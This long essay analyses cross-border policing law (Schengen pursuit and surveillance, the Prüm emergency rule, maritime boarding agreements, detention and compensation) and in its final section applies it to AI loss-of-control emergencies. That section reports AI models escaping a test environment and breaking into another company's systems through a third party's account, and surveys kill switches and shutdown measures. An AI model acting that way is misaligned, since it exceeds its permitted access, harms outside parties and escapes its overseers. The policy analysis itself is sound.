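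The eight states are a majority of the 13 that answered but not of all 27, and those that answered were probably the more enthusiastic ones. The state with the 25 km limit is also unlikely to be the only one that still has a limit, since France, Spain and Portugal all had distance limits on some borders in 2022. The Commission doesn't name the states behind any of these figures, so an officer can't use them to find out the rule on his own border.

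The Commission says the most frequent problem is the visiting officers' limited powers. Members also complained that the rules differ from border to border, that some limits on distance and time remain, that radios stop working or can't connect to the other side's network, and that officers don't share a language. Chases are especially difficult when they cross three countries or when the suspect doubles back into the country where the chase began. Pursuing officers may also carry heavier weapons than the local police.

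Some of the remedies that members suggested at the workshops need no change in the law. Neighboring forces can agree on a detailed procedure beforehand, give patrols an online card showing the rules for the country they are entering, and assure officers that insurance covers an accident abroad. The card may do more good than another treaty, because officers have no time to read a declaration from 1990 while approaching Belgium at 120 km/h.

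Police forces have continued to train for cross-border pursuits. *Slovenskí a maďarskí policajti trénovali postup pri prenasledovaní* (Teraz.sk, 2026) describes a joint exercise in which a driver suspected of smuggling migrants ignored Hungarian police and drove on toward Slovakia. Czech and Bavarian officers met in Plzeň on 5 and 6 November 2026 to go over pursuit methods, including pursuit by joint patrols, and discussed real cases, according to *Čeští a němečtí policisté měli společný workshop* (Mifková, 2026).

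### Changes since the assessment

Governments have mostly continued to work border by border. Germany and Belgium signed a new police and customs treaty on 29 April 2024, and the German government put the approval bill to parliament in 2026 (Bundesregierung, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zu dem Vertrag vom 29. April 2024*). Germany and the Netherlands are also modernizing their legal framework, and in June 2026 they reported progress in talks on a separate treaty for special intervention units (Government of the Netherlands, *joint statement on the bilateral police cooperation*, 2026).

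At EU level, Article 41 has not changed. In its May 2026 report on the state of Schengen, the European Commission concludes that the existing tools are largely sound but "require a more solid legal basis". It plans a study to map the existing agreements and help judge whether non-binding rules are still enough. Its internal security strategy also calls for a high-level group on the future of police cooperation. The legislative package that followed, described in Politis' *EU Proposes Stronger Powers for Europol and Eurojust to Combat Cross-Border Crime*, covers the two agencies, evidence orders between EU countries, and data protection, but not pursuit.

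The same May report finds that states have systematically fewer outgoing pursuits and surveillance operations than incoming ones. This can't be true of the whole area, because every pursuit that leaves one Schengen state enters another. The evaluated states may happen to receive more than they send, or police forces may record foreign operations more carefully than their own.

Some of the border checks whose removal Article 41 was meant to compensate for have returned. Ten Schengen states kept temporary controls at internal borders in 2025, though most were spot checks. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes Schengen nations to phase out border checks despite security concerns* lists nine states whose controls the Commission later reviewed, including Germany, France and the Netherlands. A spot check on a fleeing driver's route may catch him, but he can usually take another road.

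### Should Article 41 change?

Several member states told the Commission that they want a longer list of offences and common rules on weapons and the power to apprehend. The Recommendation states their basic argument that nobody should be able to escape the police by moving from one member state to another. A binding rule would also be easier to learn. At present, a German officer near the point where Germany, Belgium and Luxembourg meet may need to know three sets of rules, and a suspect can pass through all three countries in half an hour.

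Distance limits are the hardest part of the present system to defend. They stop a chase at a fixed point even when no local police are nearby, and the host state is better protected by its right to call off any pursuit at any time. Germany has let officers from four neighboring states pursue suspects without limits since the 1990s, so a state can evidently accept pursuit on the broadest terms.

One argument for national limits on pursuit is that the host state's residents bear much of the danger. They share the road with a speeding foreign patrol car, whose driver may not know the area and whose officers may carry weapons the local police do not have. States also differ on when police may use force or detain someone, and the Recommendation leaves most of those national rules unchanged. Where two neighbors already have a treaty that allows broad pursuit, a new Article 41 might add little.

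Incompatible radios strengthen the case for a distance limit. The host state's right to call off a chase is a safeguard only if the pursuing officers can hear the order. Where officers lose contact after a few kilometers, a distance limit gives the host state some control that doesn't depend on radio contact. This reason for a limit no longer applies once the radios work.

A cautious government could try lifting its limits through a bilateral treaty with a termination clause before doing so by declaration, because Article 41 doesn't let it narrow a declaration afterwards. It would need good records to judge the results. The Recommendation asks states to report each year how many pursuits their officers carried out and in which countries. Those reports would not include how many suspects escaped at a distance limit or how many chases ended in a crash, and the argument over limits depends largely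 on those two figures.

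## Crossing first and asking afterwards: urgent surveillance and imminent danger

Article 41 applies only when officers are chasing someone who was caught in the act or has escaped from custody or prison. Detectives secretly following a suspected arms dealer don't want to stop him yet, and officers who see a truck leaking gas on the far side of a border bridge may have nobody to chase. Two other European rules let officers cross in these situations before the host state has agreed. Article 40(2) of the Schengen Implementing Convention covers urgent surveillance, and Article 25 of the Prüm Convention covers imminent danger to people.

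### Surveillance with and without prior permission

Under Article 40(1), officers who are already watching a suspect in their own country, as part of a criminal investigation into an extraditable offence, may normally continue abroad only if the host state authorizes it in advance. Their state sends the request to the authority the host state has named for this purpose. The host state may refuse or attach conditions, such as a limit on the number of cars or a ban on audio equipment. According to the Council of the European Union's manual, permission can last from a couple of days to a couple of months. Since a 2003 amendment, officers may also follow a suspect's relative or friend who can help them identify or find the suspect.

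Article 40(2) applies when officers have "particularly urgent reasons" and cannot ask for permission beforehand. For example, they may learn of the offence too late to get an answer in time, even if they ask immediately. Boucht notes in *Cross-border Use of Police Powers within the EU* that urgent surveillance covers only the suspect, not relatives or friends. It is also limited to listed offences. The original list had 13, from murder to the illegal transport of toxic waste. The 2003 amendment expanded it to 19, adding terrorism, money laundering and nuclear smuggling, among others.

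The procedure has four steps.

1. The officers cross and immediately notify the host state's designated authority, while they are still following the suspect.
2. Their side immediately submits a formal request, with the reasons for crossing without permission. It may telephone first and confirm in writing.
3. The host state approves, sets conditions or refuses. If it tells the officers to stop, they must do so at once.
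4. If they have no authorization five hours after crossing the border, they must stop anyway.

The wording in the Official Journal is clear that the five hours run from the crossing, not from the notice or the request, so the officers can time them themselves. But under the SUA Protocol's four-hour rule, a boarding team has to wait for an acknowledgment before its time starts.

If the other state doesn't reply, an operation under Article 40(2) must end, whereas some boarding agreements allow one to begin. The detectives have standing permission for five hours and need express consent to continue beyond that. Neither an acknowledgment nor a request for more details extends the time.

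Suppose Spanish detectives follow a suspected arms dealer into France at 23:00 on a Friday, with only Article 40 to rely on. They give notice at once, and their request arrives at 23:20. At 01:00 a French official asks for more information. If nobody has decided by 04:00, five hours after the crossing, the detectives must let the suspect drive on unless French officers have taken over. This five-hour limit keeps running overnight, unlike the six-hour limit on holding a suspect after a pursuit. If the suspect has averaged 100 km/h, he has driven 500 km since crossing the border.

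A host state that does not want foreign detectives on its territory can therefore make them leave by not answering their request. The manual requires authorities to be able to consider requests at any hour, so that none go unanswered by accident.

Article 40 sets no distance limit, and the manual applies it to land, sea and air borders, subject to national law. Governments may have accepted such broad access because the officers have so few powers. They may watch the suspect but not challenge or arrest them, and they may not enter homes or places closed to the public. The manual accepts that in exceptional circumstances officers may step in to prevent or stop a crime, as any citizen should.

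National laws vary even among close neighbors. Boucht found that Sweden had written the five-hour limit into its statute. Finland let foreign officers continue only if no Finnish officer could take over immediately, and did not let them put a tracking device on a suspect's car. Norway went further than Article 40 and let foreign officers apprehend the suspect if necessary. Under an agreement in force since 2003, officers from the three countries may send urgent requests straight to the local police as long as they also inform the central authority, which should save time when only five hours are available.

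### Refused requests and missing rules

In its 2025 assessment, the European Commission reports that states "frequently" deny requests under Article 40 because they disagree about the procedure. Some regard surveillance as police cooperation, while others regard it as gathering evidence for a court and therefore demand a European Investigation Order, a formal request for evidence that a judge or prosecutor must issue or approve. Some demand one even for urgent surveillance. The detectives in the example would then have to find a Spanish judge or prosecutor in the middle of the night and get the order to France before 04:00.

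The Commission notes that the directive behind these orders should not apply to surveillance under the Schengen convention, but the Council's manual lists it as another legal basis for cross-border surveillance. An EU evaluation in November 2024 recommended clarifying how the directive and the convention fit together. The Commission does not say how many requests were refused, but the Council asks every state to keep national statistics on Article 40, so national authorities should be able to supply the figures.

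Article 40 also has no rules on technical surveillance. Many officials read it as covering only officers who physically cross the border. A team that wants to follow a car with a tracking device or drone has to check the relevant bilateral agreement, and only some of these agreements cover such surveillance.

Practitioners told the Commission that surveillance, especially of suspects who cross several borders, causes them the most difficulty. Thirteen member states reported that their officers still face obstacles. Even so, only ten had acted on the surveillance part of the 2022 Recommendation, while twelve had taken no steps.

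The member states are also split on whether to revise Article 40 of the treaty, with eleven in favor and fourteen seeing no need. The eleven want it to cover technical means and the exchange of information, and to specify when a judicial order is necessary. Some also want it to allow preventive surveillance, because it now applies only after someone has committed an offence. The fourteen may see no need for revision because they have good treaties with their neighbors. Some states have lifted all restrictions on surveillance that began on valid grounds at home, and at least one gives visiting surveillance officers the same powers as its own police.

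The Benelux countries' 2004 police treaty extended ordinary surveillance to escaped prisoners and to people who might lead police to them. But Vermeulen (2010), in *European Legal Framework for Active Cross-Border Search of Fugitives*, notes that the extension did not cover urgent surveillance.

### Crossing to protect people from imminent danger

On 27 May 2005, Belgium, Germany, Spain, France, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Austria signed a police cooperation treaty in Prüm, Germany. Most of it concerns sharing DNA profiles, fingerprints and other data. Article 25, printed in the Council of the European Union's *Prüm Convention* (2005), lets officers of one party enter another's territory without prior consent to avert imminent danger to "the physical integrity of individuals". This includes the danger of non-fatal injury but not a threat to property alone.

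- **Who may enter.** "Officers" of a neighboring party. The preceding article defines the word to include other officials, so it is not limited to police.
- **When.** If the harm might happen while everyone waits for the host state's officers to act or take charge.
- **How far.** Into an area "close to the border". The convention gives no figure.
- **What they may do.** Any provisional measures necessary to avert the danger, as long as the host state's law allows them.
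- **Whose orders they follow.** The host state's. They must notify it without delay, and it must confirm receipt, take the necessary measures and take charge, also without delay.
- **When they must stop.** Once the host state has taken the necessary protective measures.

Imagine that French officers on a Rhine bridge see a tanker truck overturn and start leaking gas on the German bank. The nearest German patrol is 20 minutes away. The French may cross, stop the traffic and move people out of nearby buildings, as far as German law permits. They call the German authorities as they go. When German officers have closed the road and taken over the evacuation, the French have to stop. Neither Article 40 nor Article 41 would have let them cross, because they were not following a suspect.

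Article 25 also omits both Schengen rules' ban on entering private homes and closed premises. German law would determine whether French officers could break down a door to rescue someone.

The Council's 2020 manual lists 17 EU states as covered by the convention's emergency rule, which applies at a border only if both neighbors are covered. Germany and France are covered, but Poland, the Czech Republic and Denmark are not, so German officers would need a different legal basis to cross those three borders. Finland is covered, but its Schengen land neighbors, Sweden and Norway, are not.

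### Why the EU decision left the danger rule out

Germany held the EU's rotating presidency in early 2007 and proposed copying the convention into EU law. An appendix to the House of Lords Select Committee on European Union's *Eighteenth Report* (2007) shows that a draft decision of 6 February included the danger rule, in almost the same words, as Article 18. The decision needed unanimity, and the United Kingdom objected.

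The British minister Joan Ryan gave three reasons in a letter to the committee. The rule suited countries with long land borders, where the nearest police to a train crash might be foreign, and she doubted that it was workable or desirable for the UK. It could also allow a form of pursuit, in a kidnapping for example, although the UK had stayed out of Article 41. Finally, the host state had to accept liability for foreign officers, and the UK would have needed an act of Parliament to do so.

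On 15 February the Council agreed to adopt the convention's police and judicial provisions without this one, and the next draft omitted it. The Select Committee on European Union congratulated the government, arguing that the rule could have allowed foreign officers to enter the UK "uninvited". Portugal suggested letting neighboring countries agree on such entry between themselves, and the Commission was considering whether to require such agreements. On 28 February the Council told the European Parliament that it was still debating the point.

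Ministers adopted the Prum decision on 23 June 2008, according to Statewatch's *Cross-border police cooperation (Prum Treaty Decision)*. The decision allows neighbors to send officers and equipment after a disaster or serious accident, but only when the affected state asks for them.

The British objections were mostly reasons to exempt Britain, an option Ryan had mentioned. They don't show that the rule was unsuitable for Germany and Austria. Nobody could judge the rule by its results in January 2007, because the convention had been in force between those two countries for less than two months. The UK has since left the EU and can no longer block a new proposal, though other governments may have shared its doubts.

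### Danger or a suspected offence as the trigger

| | Urgent surveillance, Article 40(2) | Imminent danger, Article 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | To keep watching a suspect | To protect people from physical harm |
| Trigger | A listed offence and no time to ask | Harm that may occur before host officers can act |
| Distance | No limit | "Close to the border" |
| Time limit | Five hours without authorization | None in hours; officers stop once the host has taken protective measures |
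| Host control | It can end the operation at any time | It gives the orders and must take charge |
| If the host doesn't answer | Officers stop after five hours | Officers may apparently continue while the danger lasts |

Silence has a different effect in each case because the consequences of stopping differ. Detectives who give up after five hours may lose a suspect, but people could die if rescuers left a leaking truck because nobody had answered the telephone.

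Under a danger rule, officers don't have to settle some legal questions that are hard to answer on the spot, such as who caused the danger, whether that person committed an offence and whether the offence is on a list. The surveillance list had to be amended in 2003 because it left out terrorism and money laundering. Article 25 covers physical danger from any cause, including an accident, and lets officers act before anyone has been hurt. Because they enter to protect people and not to collect evidence, the dispute over judicial orders should seldom arise.

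The host state has its own reasons to prefer this trigger. The people in danger are on its territory, and the permission lasts only until its own officers have the situation under control.

But "imminent danger" is harder to check than a list of offences, and the visiting officers make the first judgment themselves. In Ryan's kidnapping example, police who had reached the distance limit on a pursuit might carry on by claiming, sometimes truthfully, to be protecting the victim. The line between pursuit and protection is easy to blur, and the Select Committee on European Union's own foreword calls the deleted article a provision on "hot pursuit".

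The leaking truck and the train crash are hypothetical, so they can't show how officers and host states behave under Article 25. The manual has no chapter on using the article. Real cases may appear in the joint progress reports that the convention requires its parties to send regularly to the Council and the Commission. A government drafting a similar rule could require visiting officers to record what danger they saw, when they gave notice and when the host state took over. It could also define "close to the border" in kilometers, since staff in two control rooms may otherwise disagree about the phrase while people are still in danger.

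## Force, custody, prosecution and compensation

An officer who has lawfully boarded a ship may still have no right to break down a cabin door, lock up the crew or take them to the officer's own country for trial. If the suspicion proves unfounded, somebody has to pay for the delay. Each of these matters needs its own rule, and the rules differ between the main arrangements.

| | SUA Protocol | Usual US shiprider text | Schengen pursuit |
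|---|---|---|---|
| Force | The minimum, for safety or against obstruction | The minimum reasonably necessary | Weapons in self-defence only |
| Custody | Needs the flag state's separate authorization | Mostly with the host state | Until local police arrive, if the host state allows it |
| Trial | Flag state first, unless it consents to another state's jurisdiction | Host or flag state first, unless it waives | Normally the officers' state, after extradition |
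| Compensation | The boarding state pays | Usually a claim against the state whose officers acted | The host state pays the victim, and the officers' state reimburses it |

### How much force officers may use

Article 8bis(9) of the SUA Protocol, in the text published by the Centre for International Law, requires officers to avoid force except to keep themselves and the people on board safe, or when someone obstructs them in carrying out "the authorized actions". Any force they use must be the minimum that is necessary and reasonable.

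The rule on obstruction depends on what the flag state has permitted. If the flag state has authorized a search and the crew won't open a hold, the boarding team may cut off the padlock. But the team may not then cite the obstruction as grounds to detain the ship, because that requires separate authorization.

Roach's *Global Conventions on Maritime Crimes Involving Piratical Acts* (2013) traces the wording to a 1995 UN agreement on fish stocks. The State Department's analysis, printed by the US Senate, describes the rule as similar to the force clauses in other US maritime agreements. The usual shiprider text also limits force to the minimum reasonably necessary.

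The French navy's interception of the *Winner* in June 2002 shows how force can escalate. According to the European Court of Human Rights' judgment in *Medvedyev and Others v. France* (2010), the ship ignored radio calls and steered dangerously close to the French frigate and its speedboat. The *Winner*'s crew threw packages overboard, and the French recovered one containing about 100 kilos of cocaine. The frigate gave warnings, fired warning shots and then fired at the ship, which stopped. On board, a commando fired at the floor to warn a crew member who refused to obey. The bullet ricocheted and hit the man, who died in a Dakar hospital a week later.

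### US strikes on suspected drug boats

Since September 2025 the US military has been attacking suspected drug boats instead of boarding them. *Timeline of US Strikes Against Alleged Drug Boats* (Doherty, 2025) records strikes in the Caribbean and the eastern Pacific. A strike on 30 November 2026 killed six people and was the 73rd the military had disclosed, according to *US military kills 6 in Caribbean strike on alleged drug-trafficking boat* (Inquisitr, 2026). Another on 5 December killed two people and brought the total to at least 248 dead, according to *U.S. military destroys alleged drug boat in Caribbean Sea, killing 2 people* (CBS News, 2026), though news agencies' counts vary slightly.

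The strikes bypass the boarding procedures. Nobody searches the boat, and the strikes have killed most of the people who might have stood trial. After the November strike, Southern Command, the US military headquarters for the region, wrote that "confirmed intelligence" had shown the boat was carrying drugs. It didn't give the names or nationalities of the dead, or the exact location. The Associated Press, quoted by Inquisitr, notes that the administration has offered little evidence for its claims.

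The US government's justification is that it is fighting a war. In October 2025 it notified Congress that the United States was in a "non-international armed conflict" with drug cartels it had designated as terrorist organizations. In such a conflict, soldiers may kill enemy fighters without first trying to arrest them.

Critics reply that drug smuggling is a crime, not an armed attack, and that the cartels are not fighting the United States in the organized, sustained way the law of war requires. The UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, said on 31 October 2025 that the strikes violated human rights law and called for them to stop. Ceder (2026) reported in *US kills 6 in alleged drug boat strike as legal concerns persist* that the dispute was still open a year later.

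An earlier American position helps the critics. In 2007 the State Department recommended joining the SUA Protocol on the understanding that "armed conflict" does not include riots or "isolated and sporadic acts of violence". According to the U.S. Senate document, the department wanted to stop terrorists from escaping trial by claiming to be at war. The Protocol doesn't cover drug smuggling, so this understanding doesn't settle the argument. But it is hard to see why carrying cocaine should count as armed conflict if sporadic terrorist violence does not.

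In November 2025, some partners of the United States objected to its strikes on suspected drug boats. CNN reported that Britain had stopped sharing information about such boats because its officials considered the strikes illegal. The US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, disputed the report. Colombia's president, Gustavo Petro, ordered his security forces to suspend intelligence sharing, but his ministers soon indicated that cooperation would continue. Trinidad and Tobago's prime minister welcomed the strikes.

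The effect on formal agreements seems limited so far, since Liberia signed a new shiprider agreement with the United States in May 2026. Ordinary interceptions could still suffer, because the task force that finds smuggling boats for the Coast Guard relies partly on British and other allied ships and aircraft. A host state that wants boardings but not strikes could add a clause forbidding lethal attacks that use information or access given under the agreement.

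### Who holds the suspects and who tries them

Under the SUA Protocol, the flag state has the first right to prosecute suspects in any case that results from a boarding. It keeps that right, and the right to seize the ship, even after letting another state detain the ship and its crew. It may consent to a trial elsewhere if its constitution and laws allow that.

The other state must have jurisdiction of its own under Article 6 of the convention. According to Roach, each party must be able to try offences committed in its territory, on its ships or by its nationals, and to try any suspect in its territory whom it doesn't extradite. It may also claim jurisdiction when someone attacks its nationals or tries to coerce its government.

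Suppose French officers find parts for a nuclear weapon on a Panamanian freighter, and the Greek man who arranged the shipment is on board. Panama can try him because the ship flies its flag, and Greece can try him because he is a Greek national. France may have no link to the offence until he is on French soil. His lawyers could therefore argue that Panama's consent to the French taking him there was invalid, because France had no jurisdiction over him when Panama gave it. Panama and France could reduce that risk by agreeing in writing, before the voyage, which court will try him and under which law.

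The usual shiprider agreement gives the host state the "primary right" to deal with ships and suspects caught in its waters, and gives the flag state the same right over its own ships on the high seas. Either may waive that right and let the United States apply American law. A small state may want to do so if its courts are slow or a long drug trial would be expensive. The agreement should set a deadline for this decision and name the official who can make it, because the suspects stay in custody while the two governments discuss the waiver.

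### How US courts accept proof of consent

When the United States prosecutes people caught with drugs on a foreign ship, the American court's jurisdiction depends partly on the flag state's consent. The Maritime Drug Law Enforcement Act, which covers these cases, makes consent easy to prove. The flag state may give it by radio or telephone, and a certificate from the secretary of state or a designated official proves it conclusively. The judge decides whether the court has jurisdiction, without the jury.

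The defendant therefore can't win by showing that the foreign official who answered the telephone had no power to consent. He also can't rely on a breach of international law as a defence, because under the act only a foreign state can raise that objection.

The same rule applies to a flag state's answer about registration. In *United States v. Hernandez* (2017), the defendants argued that their boat was registered in Guatemala. A federal appeals court upheld jurisdiction because the certificate recorded that Guatemala could neither confirm nor deny the registration, and under the act that answer makes a boat stateless.

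French courts gave the *Winner*'s crew slightly more room to contest Cambodia's consent. The appeal court in Rennes treated the French embassy's telegram reporting that consent as authoritative "until proven otherwise", so the crew could try to disprove it. The court rejected their argument that nobody knew the exact status of the official who had signed for Cambodia. France's highest criminal court dismissed their next appeal in January 2003, finding that Cambodia had authorized the interception "expressly and without restriction".

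### Medvedyev v. France: consent that did not mention the crew

Nine of the crew had filed a complaint with the European Court of Human Rights in December 2002, a few weeks before that ruling. They were Ukrainian, Romanian, Greek and Chilean. By the time of the European Court's final judgment, French courts had convicted three of them of a drug conspiracy and acquitted the other six.

The French boarded the *Winner* off Cape Verde on 13 June 2002. The ship was in such poor condition that it could not go faster than 5 knots, and a tug took it to Brest with the crew under guard. The crew arrived on 26 June, after thirteen days in detention at sea, and saw investigating judges that afternoon.

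France's legal basis for detaining them was Cambodia's note, which authorized France to act against the ship. France could not rely on the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea or the 1988 UN drug convention for Cambodia's agreement, because Cambodia had not joined either one.

On 29 March 2010 the court's Grand Chamber, its highest panel, ruled by ten votes to seven that the detention at sea had violated the right to liberty. Article 5 of the European Convention on Human Rights requires detention to have a clear basis in law, and the majority found two faults with the note.

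- It didn't mention the crew, so it did not clearly cover locking them up. Cambodia sent an explanatory note in September 2008, but the court did not consider this decisive because it came six years late and the crew could not have known of it at the time.
- The crew could not have foreseen French intervention on this basis, even with legal advice. The two countries had no standing treaty, and France had shown no established practice of boarding Cambodian ships. The judges added that a smuggler's expectation of prosecution somewhere is a different matter from a law that allows a particular state to detain him.

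The seven dissenting judges considered the exchange of notes a valid international agreement. In their view, a navy can hardly intercept a ship and take legal action over its cargo without controlling the people on board. They also pointed out that diplomatic notes are usually confidential, and have to be for an operation like this to work. They added that the crew's behavior showed they knew the risk they were taking.

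The dissenters have a practical point, since a boarding team that finds a hundred kilos of cocaine can't leave the crew free to retake the ship. But that is a good reason to mention the crew in the note, and France could easily have asked Cambodia to add a sentence about them.

That sentence would have fixed only the first fault. To fix the second, the two states would have needed an agreement made before the chase that a lawyer could look up. The European Court of Human Rights suggested treaties like the 2003 Caribbean agreement on drug trafficking. If France and Cambodia had published such an agreement, with an express power to detain the crew during the voyage to port, France would probably have won on this point.

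An agreement that covered only boarding and search would not have been enough to permit detention. The SUA Protocol's two kinds of advance notification have the same limit. A later authorization from the flag state would have a firmer legal basis than Cambodia's note, because Article 8bis(6) of the Protocol, a published treaty, provides for it. The authorization should still name the people as well as the ship.

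The crew of the *Winner* also complained that they had not seen a judge promptly, and they lost that argument by nine votes to eight. The majority relied on an earlier case, *Rigopoulos v. Spain*, in which the court had accepted sixteen days at sea before the detainees saw a judge, because the ship was 5,500 km from Spain when officers stopped it. A standing agreement would not have made the *Winner*'s voyage to port any faster.

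Eight judges thought the cases were quite different, because a Spanish court had supervised the *Rigopoulos* detention almost from the start and formally ordered it within days, while in the French case a public prosecutor had supervised the detention of the *Winner*'s crew. The eight suggested that a judge could have sailed with the frigate, or that the navy could have flown the crew to France or carried them on a faster ship. The frigate had taken only six days to reach the *Winner* from Brest. A drafter can avoid the issue by requiring officers to put detained people in touch with a judge by radio or video within a fixed number of hours.

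The judgment binds European states but not the United States, where the secretary of state's certificate would still have settled the question of consent. Because it may be unclear during the boarding which country will hold the crew, a joint European and American operation should meet the stricter European standard from the start.

### Who pays when the suspicion was wrong

Under Article 8bis(10) of the SUA Protocol, the boarding state is liable if its grounds for acting prove unfounded and the ship has done nothing to justify the measures. It is also liable if the measures were unlawful or went beyond what was reasonably required given the information available.

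The first rule doesn't require fault, so the officers' government pays if their suspicions were wrong, even if they had excellent reasons for them. The second rule can also protect a guilty ship, for example if officers wreck its engine for no good reason. Authorizing the boarding doesn't by itself make the flag state liable, which should make it easier for a small registry to agree.

Roach notes that the 1958 High Seas Convention and the UN protocol on migrant smuggling also require compensation when the suspicion behind a boarding proves unfounded. US treaties with flag states on weapons cargo generally leave claims to the boarding state's domestic law.

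Claimants may find it harder to collect compensation than to prove their claims. The Protocol obliges states to provide "effective recourse", but according to Roach this does not require a particular remedy, a particular court or binding dispute settlement. The State Department reads the clause the same way, in almost identical words, but the two readings are hardly independent, since Roach handled law of the sea matters at the department until 2009.

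In the United States, the owner of a damaged ship applies to the Navy or the Coast Guard, which can pay claims they consider justified. The State Department describes these as administrative procedures rather than judicial remedies, so the service that caused the damage also makes the first decision on the claim.

Schengen's system is simpler for the victim. Under Article 43 of the convention, published in the Official Journal, the host state compensates people harmed by foreign officers on the same terms as if its own police had caused the harm. The officers' state must then reimburse the full amount. If a German patrol car hits a parked van during a chase in France, the van's owner claims from the French authorities under French law, without having to deal with Germany. But if the patrol car damages French government property, France bears the loss, because the states have agreed not to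 charge each other for damage they suffer themselves.

Article 42 treats visiting officers as officers of the host state for crimes committed by or against them. A suspect who attacks German officers in France faces the same charge as if he had attacked French police, and a German officer who commits an offence there is treated as a French officer would be.

### An innocent ship held for two days

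Suppose officers with the flag state's permission to search a freighter board it on a tip that it is carrying centrifuge parts. After 12 hours they have found only tractor parts. They hold the ship for another 36 hours while experts at home look at photographs, without asking the flag state for permission to detain it. The ship costs $20,000 a day to hire. The delay leads to a $15,000 penalty for late delivery, and the search causes $5,000 of damage to the cargo.

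The boarding state owes the full $60,000 loss because its suspicion was unfounded, even though the tip looked convincing. The flag state owes nothing. The hire contract and the cargo's ownership determine who may claim each part.

If the master had panicked and thrown papers overboard as the officers approached, the boarding state could argue that this justified the search and that it owes nothing under the first rule. It would still have trouble justifying the last 36 hours, because the flag state had not authorized any detention. Those hours account for $30,000 of the hire and probably much of the late-delivery penalty.

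If the officers were American, the claimants might not recover the $55,000 lost through delay. The U.S. Senate document describes the Navy and Coast Guard procedures as a way to pay for damaged property, which clearly includes the $5,000 of cargo damage but may not include losses from delay. The Protocol itself is broader and requires recourse for "damage, harm or loss". Drafters could avoid this dispute by listing hire, fuel and late-delivery penalties in the agreement as recoverable losses. They could also set a deadline for payment.

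No payment under Article 8bis(10) is publicly known. The State Department gives no figures for claims that the Navy or the Coast Guard has paid, and Schengen states' payments under Article 43 would appear only in national accounts, if at all. The best-documented award is in *Medvedyev*, where the court ordered France to pay €5,000 to each of the nine men, including the three whom French courts had convicted, and €10,000 jointly for their legal costs. The award was for unlawful detention under the European Convention on Human Rights and did not cover the ship or the delay.

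## How an AI emergency differs from a suspect ship or a fugitive

Coast guards and police can usually see what they are chasing, and they can tell which state to call from the ship's flag or the next border. In an AI emergency, officials may know only that some system is breaking into computers, without knowing who runs it or where its machines are. Once officials find the machines, technicians on site can probably switch them off sooner than any foreign officer could.

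### What counts as loss of control

Researchers call the underlying problem "loss of control", but definitions differ on how bad things must get before the term applies. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reserves it for cases in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a study for the US research organization RAND, requires only that human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous system, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026, sets a still lower threshold by defining a "loss-of-control scenario" as a model carrying out a risky action that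 its developer did not intend (Rozen, 2026, *AI 'kill switch' bill floated by US House lawmakers*).

In an incident disclosed that month, OpenAI models left their test environment during a security test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. The bill's definition probably covers this incident, but Bengio and colleagues' does not, because people regained control without extreme cost. A treaty that used their definition might let officers act only once regaining control had become extremely costly, while the bill's wording could cover a fairly ordinary malfunction. Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds for when an incident should trigger an emergency response, so drafters have no agreed standard to use instead.

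Experts also disagree about how likely the severe cases are. Some consider them implausible and others think they could end in human extinction, according to a February 2026 report by Bengio and colleagues. They judged that current systems posed no immediate risk of loss of control, partly because AI agents still failed at long tasks. Five months later, Hugging Face published a timeline of an intrusion that had lasted four and a half days. In *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a US think tank, places this and two other sets of incidents at Level 2 on a scale that ends at Level 5, where control has fundamentally broken down.

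Governments have begun to plan for AI emergencies. China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists "artificial intelligence security" incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025).

### Ways to stop a system in another country

The simplest response is to make the operator stop the system. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down (sponsors' announcement, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI*, 2026). The Department of Homeland Security could order developers to use that ability.

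An order like this can take effect abroad without officers travelling there. If an American company rents machines in Finland, the US government can order the company to switch off its model there, and the company can do so through its own account. But DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) points out that the order depends on the company's cooperation. It is also of limited use if the operator is in another country, or if the system is using an account the operator doesn't control. The agent in the Hugging Face case used a customer's account on the cloud platform of a third company, Modal Labs, according to a Reuters report cited by GovTech.

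If the operator can't or won't act, someone can cut the machines' network connection or power. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, sorts such measures into three classes. Class 0 measures disrupt at most a single data center. Class 1 measures shut down groups of machines or whole cloud regions, or disrupt networks. Class 2 is an emergency shutdown of critical infrastructure such as the power supply, which could interrupt medical care, food and water for billions of people. Gruetzemacher expects few incidents to involve only two or three data centers, because one that spreads beyond a single data center is likely to keep spreading.

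The authorities can also seize or disable the machines, which preserves evidence and prevents anyone from turning them back on. Gruetzemacher warns that lifting the emergency measures before removing the threat returns everyone to the original situation. A permission that covers only disconnection would therefore leave open who decides when the machines may restart.

Some proposals would affect countries well beyond the host state. Vermeer, a RAND researcher, explores three options with global reach that the United States could in theory use alone: a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, a shutdown of the whole internet, and specialized AI tools used against the rogue system. The first two would harm countries with no connection to the incident, and no host state could consent on their behalf.

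*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is meant to prevent such an emergency. A coalition led by the United States and China would restrict AI training and research. Nobody could keep computing power equal to more than 16 H100s, a type of advanced AI chip, outside monitored facilities, and inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips. Enforcement would begin with diplomacy and sanctions and could escalate to disrupting a forbidden project. The treaty targets people who build dangerous AI, but its record of where the chips are would also help officials find a system that had escaped human control. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues concede that the political will for the treaty does not yet exist.

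### The facts that decide whether advance permission can work

| | Ship or fugitive | AI emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the place | Officers usually have the suspect in sight | Investigators may have to trace the machines through several companies |
| States involved | Usually one or two | One, or many at once |
| Time available | Minutes for a car, hours for a ship | Anything from under an hour to months |
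| Who is nearest | The foreign crew or patrol | Usually the data center's staff |
| Type of action | In person | In person or remote |
| Owner | The shipowner or driver | Developer, customer, cloud company and building owner may all differ |
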